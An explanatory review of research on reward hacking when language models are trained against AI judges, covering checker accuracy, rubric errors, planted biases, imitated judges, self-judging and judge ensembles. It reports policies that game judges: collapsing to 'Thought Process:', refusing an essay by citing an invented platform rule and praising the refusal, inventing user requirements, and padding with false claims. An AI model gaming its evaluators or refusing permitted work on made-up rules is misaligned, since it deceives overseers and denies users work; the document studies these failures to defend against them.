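In most training experiments so far, researchers chose the judge's mistakes themselves. A working AI judge has many faults at once, and its developer doesn't know most of them. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models on scores from real judges, or close imitations of them, and checked the results with a separate measure.

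Some of these runs failed crudely. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Anyone who read a few outputs would notice this failure, but others were much harder to see.

### Five checkers with an answer key

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring how accurate a judge must be. Its test has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. The researchers chose five checkers with very different scores on this test and used each as the reward for training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with GRPO. They then compared the trained models' accuracy on three other sets of problems with known answers.

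Half of the responses in the test are right, so Youden's J follows directly from the accuracy:

J = 2 × accuracy − 1

The last column of the table comes from a harder test of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two.

| Checker | Accuracy | J | Accuracy on the hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | 52% |
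| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67% | 0.34 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | 34% |

Yan and colleagues report clear gains with the top two judges and write that weaker ones "may even degrade" the policy. Gupta and Joshi summarise the runs more firmly, saying that judges scoring 92% or higher improved the policy and those scoring 81% or lower left it worse than it began. No judge scored between 81% and 92%, so even by their account the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

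If the errors had been random, none of the five checkers should have made the policy worse, because all of them have a J above zero. Rad and colleagues' policy improved even at a J of 0.3. Either the weaker checkers made systematic errors that training reinforced, or they were less accurate on this policy's answers than on the test answers, which came from 22 other models. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to biased rewards, but they didn't measure whether the policy exploited those biases.

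A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. A checker that accepts a third of right answers and no wrong ones scores 67%, the same as one that accepts every right answer and two thirds of wrong ones. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, wrongful rejections mostly delayed training, while wrongful acceptances could stop or reverse it. Rule-based programs such as math-verify mostly err by rejecting right answers. Math-verify's 67% also includes near-chance accuracy on multiple-choice and text answers. It scored 86% on numbers and 76% on algebraic expressions, which matter more for training on mathematics.

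Another experiment suggests that the gap between 67% and 92% can matter very little. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing math-verify with xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. Versions of xVerify scored 83% to 92% on the main VerifyBench test.

The choice of test matters too. Qwen3-4B was one of the two checkers that clearly helped in training, but on the hard test it scored barely above the 71% that a checker would get by rejecting everything, and it scored below math-verify.

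Finally, these checkers were all given the correct answer. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and the best of the twelve models tested this way reached only 80%, so a rule requiring 92% would exclude all twelve. These runs don't establish a cut-off for judges that work without a reference answer or for tasks other than mathematics.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

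The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. As the reference standard, they used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

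Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong credits before training, share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
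| Wrong refusals before training, share of all verdicts | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| New credits that were wrong during training | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first and last rows have different denominators, which explains much of the jump from 10.3% to 39%. If a judge credits 30 out of 100 criteria and 10 of those credits are wrong, then wrong credits make up 10% of its verdicts but a third of its credits. The share of credits that are wrong matters more than the overall error rate because training reinforces what the judge credits.

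GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was still getting better at satisfying the judge. This suggests that the later rise to 65% did not happen only because the policy had run out of real improvements, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini.

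In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the policy write answers while shown the rubric, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. This measure tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and peaked within 100 steps of the peak in that reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no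 useful signal for when to stop training.

### A good judge with a poor rubric

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training raised the medical policy's rubric scores from the panel. When the panel used the rubrics to compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, it picked the trained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three models compare the answers without a rubric, and the panel picked the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

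On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet many such criteria by writing more, and its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

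This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the problem. The panel's preference for the untrained model may also partly reflect a taste for brevity. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges penalise padding, and the trained policy lost most on conciseness. But a taste for brevity wouldn't explain the increase in false claims.

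Quality fell less with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In a comparison of all four runs without rubrics, overall quality fell by 2.26 points for the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the same figure as Qwen3-4B's accuracy on VerifyBench. A judge at that level improved the policy there, but here the policy became better at meeting the criteria and worse at answering the question. Measuring how accurately a judge applies a rubric cannot reveal this problem. HealthBench scores didn't show it either, probably because the benchmark's rubrics also mostly reward content.

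Each of the four settings had a single training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Which biases a policy finds, and when

A real judge's biases are hard to study because several may act at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore imitated them one at a time. A language-model judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy of the model added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. The score without the bonus was the baseline for comparison.

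The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of four reward biases on two tasks: following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature it rewarded had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned a bonus | Start on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Start on HealthBench | Odds ratio |
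| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | | step 68 | 1.02 |
| A certain format | step 301 | 0.86 | never | |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. At 0.53, it might appear in 10% of unsuccessful answers and 5.6% of successful ones. On each task, the policy was slower to exploit features with a lower odds ratio. Ordinary training makes a feature more common if it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy soon receives the bonus often. When a feature mostly appears in bad answers, the loss of quality offsets some of the bonus.

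The biases that took longest to find did the most damage. The table gives the trained policies' HealthBench scores for the medical runs and their IFBench scores for the VerInstruct runs. IFBench is a separate test of instruction following.

| | IFBench | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
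| Bonus for phrases of blessing | | 43.2 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

This fits the experiments that planted "python" as a trigger, where the worst collapses came from features that usually accompanied wrong answers. It also means that a short pilot run can be misleading, since a developer who stopped after 300 steps would have seen no sign of the bias toward self-praise on either task.

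In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time, so a longer run might have ended differently. Some features are also harder to produce than others. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Once exploitation began, the format spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected its speed.

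A flat bonus of 0.5 is probably much stronger and cleaner than most biases of real judges. The order in which the policy found these biases is probably more informative than the exact step numbers, although it comes from only six runs.

### Judges that imitate a better judge

Running a large judge on every answer takes a lot of compute, so a developer might train a small one to imitate it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

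Liu and colleagues then used the small judges to train three policies on everyday requests for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results. When the small judges didn't reason, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. The small judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the fall either, at any of four strengths.

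When models were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The small judges' agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 ordinary answers, would not have predicted which of them would produce this rise.

| Small judge | Alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's score during training |
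| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, developed its own reasoning | 0.86 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | kept rising |
| 4B, developed its own reasoning | 0.85 | rose, then fell |

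Liu and colleagues found that the high-scoring answers tricked the judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade writing essays. It marked the end of its response, then added text that praised the refusal as correct and quoted the rule, which it had invented for this request. The gold judge treated the rule as real and concluded that the answer deserved a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from this policy, and all of them used the same strategy.

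The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and rewriting them several times to target this trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 judges the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, by comparing a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on this part, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Its score on the benchmark's hard technical prompts was much lower, at 39.1%.

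Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It added made-up requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

The gold judge's scores were therefore misleading in the runs where they were highest. By those scores, reasoning judges make far better rewards, but the scores can't show whether the policies became more helpful, and the answers that Liu and colleagues read suggest the opposite. In the other runs, the falling scores correctly indicated that the policies were getting worse.

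A likely explanation is that the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so any trick that fooled them would probably fool the gold judge too. Judges of the same size that developed their own reasoning, without copying the gold judge's, agreed with it about as much, but the policies they trained did not fool it. The gold judge is an independent check only if its errors differ from the training judge's. Imitation makes a small judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but it also makes the two judges' errors more alike.

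### More convincing answers to the same problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used one model as both the policy and the judge, as some self-improvement methods do. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked the results on 1,319 new questions with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw. The first two rows of the table are averages of three runs, and the other rows come from one of those runs.

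| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Youden's J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

A judge with a J of 0.31 would score 66% on a balanced test like VerifyBench, and one with a J of 0.06 would score 53%, barely better than guessing. The same judge's J fell from the higher value to the lower in two rounds because the policy's answers had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes.

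Accuracy was low because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. The gap between how often the judge accepts answers and how often they are right is:

gap = share wrong × false positive rate − share right × false negative rate

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which was about 80% here. When the policy could reason at length, it got 76% to 88% right, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are the ones where a developer would most want it to improve.

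When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by only 3 points. This brief training could therefore do little to improve accuracy, which makes the flat accuracy under the judge weaker evidence against it. But training on the answer key didn't raise the judge's acceptance rate, so the extra acceptances came from training on the judge's verdicts.

Judges that had no role in training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers. That share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B.

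Telling the judge to recompute the answer before deciding didn't help much. On a sample of 128 questions, it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Presumably, the policy's answer influenced the judge's calculation when the judge didn't have to commit to its own answer first. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. That version could serve as the reward without accepting any of about 380 wrong answers.

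This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Here the judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the policy managed in its restricted format. Zhou also had judges choose the best of 16 programs per problem, without any training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters accepted its choices 59 percentage points more often than they passed the tests. Having it commit to its own solution first widened this gap to 64 points, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The same step narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For essays or medical advice, there is no simple way to check whether the judge's answer matches the one it is grading, because two good answers can differ completely.

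### What a test score can predict

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was most useful for comparing similar judges on the same task, such as GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4o-mini, or Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-1.7B. It was a poor guide to choosing between different kinds of judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. Testing a judge with deliberate attacks may not be enough either. Gupta and Joshi also describe a reward model that resisted such attacks, yet 43% of the reward a policy gained from it disappeared when the policy's answers were rephrased.

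Zhou proposes a simple risk score that combines facts about the judge and the policy:

risk = false positive rate before training × share of the policy's answers that are wrong

For the Qwen3-4B judge and policy above, this gives 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, the judge accepted only 13% of wrong answers at the start, so the risk couldn't exceed 0.13. Training also inflated its verdicts less. The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings from most to least inflated. Calculating it requires a sample of the policy's own answers that are known to be right or wrong, which a general benchmark doesn't provide.

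Even a good risk score can't predict how a single run will turn out. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no clear change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar split in an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which five of ten runs with one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. All five Gemma runs began with the same judge and the same policy, so no test of the judge beforehand could have distinguished the good runs from the bad ones. During training, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40% in the three bad runs, but stayed below 25% in the other two.

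## Which ways of combining judges resist exploitation

A policy that has learned to fool one judge may not fool another, so one defence is to score every answer with several judges. How much this helps depends on how their scores are combined, and even more on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Five rules on three answers

Suppose five judges each give three answers a mark out of ten. The first answer is honest, the second exploits a weakness in one judge, and the third exploits a weakness that three of the judges share. The table shows how five rules for combining the marks would score each answer. The trimmed mean averages the marks that remain after dropping the highest and lowest. The disagreement penalty subtracts the standard deviation of the marks from their mean.

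| Rule | Honest: 7, 7, 6, 7, 6 | Exploits one judge: 10, 7, 6, 6, 5 | Exploits three judges: 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | Noise left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.6 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| Median | 7.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.29 |

The answer that exploits one judge beats the honest one only under the mean. The answer that exploits three judges wins under the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, but loses under the minimum and the disagreement penalty. It would also win under a weaker penalty that subtracted less than about 0.7 of the standard deviation. An answer that got a 9 from all five judges would win under every rule.

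The median gives the third answer full marks because it ignores the two judges who weren't fooled. But it gives no reward for fooling only one judge, which may make it harder for the policy to learn gradually to fool three.

The last column shows how much noise each rule leaves, measured as the error variance after combining five judges whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The mean leaves the least noise. The minimum leaves more than twice as much, about the same as averaging two judges.

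Like trimming in skating, the median can discard a correct low mark from a single judge. The disagreement penalty can instead give too much weight to a single judge who is wrong. If four judges give 10 and a fifth wrongly gives 5, the score after the penalty is 7.0, the same as if all five had given 7.

An over-strict judge can remove the protection that comes from taking the minimum mark. If one judge always marks three points too low, its mark will nearly always be the lowest and so determine the reward. A policy that learned to fool that judge could then gain up to three points without fooling any of the others. Subtracting each judge's average mark within the group of answers before taking the minimum would prevent this.

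For pass/fail verdicts, the median is a majority vote and the minimum requires a unanimous pass. If five judges each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with independent errors, a majority vote accepts 99% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.83. Unanimity accepts 59% of right answers and 0.2% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.59, about the same as one judge alone. Unanimity might still be the safer reward, because wrongful rejections mostly just delayed training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. But if any one judge consistently rejects a category of right answers, unanimity rejects the whole category, as happened to the capitals of former states.

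### What happened with reward-model ensembles

Researchers first tested these rules on ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large reward model supplies the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In some tests they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

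In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, using the judges' minimum score or penalising the variance between their scores prevented overoptimisation, but using the mean did not when the comparisons contained mistakes. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed that second penalty to be 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

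Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but two made from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

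Ensembles built from different copies worked better than ensembles built from one. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by the mean score of five reward models from different copies beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for five from the same copy and 85% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall.

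Even the best ensembles rewarded some undesirable changes in the policy's answers. Training the policy to be a helpful assistant led it to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Training it to write good summaries doubled their length, and training it to keep summaries factual made them shorter and led it to leave out numbers. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so no rule for combining their scores could have detected them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy toward answers unlike any the reward models learned from, where they all make the same error.

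Researchers still disagree about using the minimum of the judges' scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favours it over the mean. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that a worst-case rule protects against overoptimisation. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers that are likely under all of them. It learns directly from comparisons, so the proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning against judges.

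### How many votes a panel is worth

If judges' errors are correlated, a panel carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose k judges have equal error variance and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is then the same as for this many independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges count as nine effective votes when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

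*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine language models from seven developers is worth. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges supply 1.96 of these, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

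Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence that the judges were right than it seems. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would almost never all be wrong together.

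Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than from different developers (0.39), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and cut the number of effective votes to 1.94. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

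Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because many items are ambiguous and people disagreed about them too. But on RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

For reward models, shared origins are an obvious cause. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

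### Why an earlier study favoured juries

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three cheap models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared how well the panel and GPT-4 agreed with people. The first three rows of the table give Cohen's kappa on question-answering datasets, and the last gives the correlation with human rankings of chatbots.

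| | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 and clearly beat it, but on question answering the panel did only about as well as its best member. Part of its lead over GPT-4 came from the instructions GPT-4 was given, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73.

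Kohli's claim that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge isn't quite right, because they also report each member's results. But the distinction between the average judge and the best judge does help reconcile the two studies. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a judge picked at random. Finding the best judge requires items with known answers. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who can't tell which judge is best, but finding the best judge is preferable when possible.

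### What searching for high scores does to a panel

Effective votes describe a panel's accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what happens when a system searches for the answer with the highest average score. They split each judge's error on an answer into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. For k judges:

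error variance of the mean = shared variance + specific variance / k

average disagreement = specific variance × (k − 1) / k

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Both averaging and disagreement are limited to the error specific to each judge, which averaging reduces and disagreement measures. The table compares two panels of five judges that are equally accurate individually.

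| | Shared variance | Specific variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Panel B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Panel B's judges disagree a quarter as much as Panel A's, but their average score has four times the error variance, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic calculated from the scores alone can reveal the shared part. Finding it requires outside evidence or an extra assumption.

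Their main result limits how far the panel overrates the answer it selects. If the system picks the highest-scoring of n answers, then:

average overstatement ≤ b + √(2 × v × log n)

Here b is the panel's average leniency on the question, which doesn't affect the choice, and v is the error variance of the mean. The errors' tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v.

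The proof bounds the largest error among the n answers, which the selected answer's error can't exceed. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all the answers. The assumption about tails limits the average of each term to e^(t² × v / 2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log n) / t + t × v / 2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 × log n / v), which gives the formula.

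Since v is one judge's error variance divided by the effective votes, the bound also shows how many more answers a panel can choose among with the same limit on overstatement. The limit for one judge choosing among 16 answers is the same as for five judges with Kohli's average correlation choosing among about 220, or five independent judges choosing among about a million.

These figures are less reassuring for training. A rare error that earns undeserved full marks can add little to the variance and still determine which answer wins, so the assumption about tails may fail. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors continue to meet that assumption throughout the search. They say this may not hold for a policy in training, which keeps moving toward answers the judges overrate.

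They also tested six rules on real answers. A very small language model, with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer.

| Rule | Problems with a right answer selected |
| --- | --- |
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
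| CARE, which tries to remove shared bias | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 13 |

Selecting answers by the mean score of all five judges raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean also overrated the selected answers less than the average single judge did. No other combining rule clearly selected better answers.

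The audit was too small to show which rule is best, because the panel rules differed by only one or two problems. It also covered only one task and one answer-writing model, which got just 3% of its answers right. But even the best rules missed more than two thirds of the problems they could have solved, so the choice of rule was not the main obstacle.

### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one of the rules in that audit, is the most ambitious attempt to deal with shared error using only the judges' scores. It assumes that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. One is quality, and the others might be length or writing style. The method uses correlations between the judges' scores to separate links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them, and takes the strongest common factor as quality. It then weights the judges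 by how closely they follow this factor.

This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, because CARE adds an assumption about which factor represents quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking that assumption against a small set of answers scored by people if it might be wrong.

On 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small judges, CARE usually beat simpler ways of combining them. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% compared with a majority vote, though on that dataset it was only 9% better than a plain average.

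Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges empty answers that are known to fool them. A majority vote accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and CARE never did. But for four of the six tricks, CARE still accepted 37% to 50% of the empty answers, and a policy can exploit the judges with only one trick that works.

All these tests used fixed sets of answers. In training, the assumption could become less true as the policy improves. Once most of the policy's answers are about equally good, the judges' shared bias toward longer answers might cause larger differences in score than quality does, and CARE would then treat length as quality.

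### A panel as the reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B directly against a panel on school mathematics. They asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

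They then used the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers as judges, and averaged their rewards. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

This result is more discouraging than it may seem, because averaging logarithms gives a sceptical judge extra influence. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31. The policy still found incorrect answers that raised the reward. However, the judges were small, and one of them was changing along with the policy.

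Yue and Vance's majority vote of five judges failed in a different way, by rejecting the same category of correct answers as its individual judges. Both results fit a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that, as an ensemble grows, training on its average approaches the ideal policy if the judges' errors cancel out. If the judges share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that best fits that bias.

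A developer can check whether judges share weaknesses before the main training run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether exploits carry over from one judge to another, as well as whether the judges agree. One way to test for carryover is to train a model briefly against one judge and have the others score its outputs. If the others also give the exploits high scores, adding them to the panel will give little protection.

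### Changing the judge during training

A developer could pick one judge at random each time instead of asking them all. This takes no more computation than using a single judge, and exploiting one judge's weakness would raise the score only when that judge was picked. But like skating's random draw, it adds noise without changing the average effect of a biased judge. In the first table, the answer that exploits one judge would still average 6.8, compared with 6.6 for the honest answer.

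GRPO can change this outcome because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a group contains only those two answers, and one randomly chosen judge scores both. The higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is one point or three. The first judge scores the exploit higher, the next two score the answers equally, and the last two score the honest answer higher, so the honest answer has the higher average advantage. Drawing one judge per group works somewhat like a vote, because a judge's extreme score counts no more than a slight preference, but it doesn't stop the answer that exploits three judges.

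If the system draws a new judge for each answer instead, an answer can win just because it got a lenient judge.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of rotation. It picked one reward model for each batch of questions, trained the policy on that model's preferences, and used the results to guide later choices. On reasoning tasks, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher than when averaging all the reward models and 1.5 points higher than when using the best one throughout. On general requests, the resulting policy won 71% of comparisons against one trained by going through the reward models in a fixed order.

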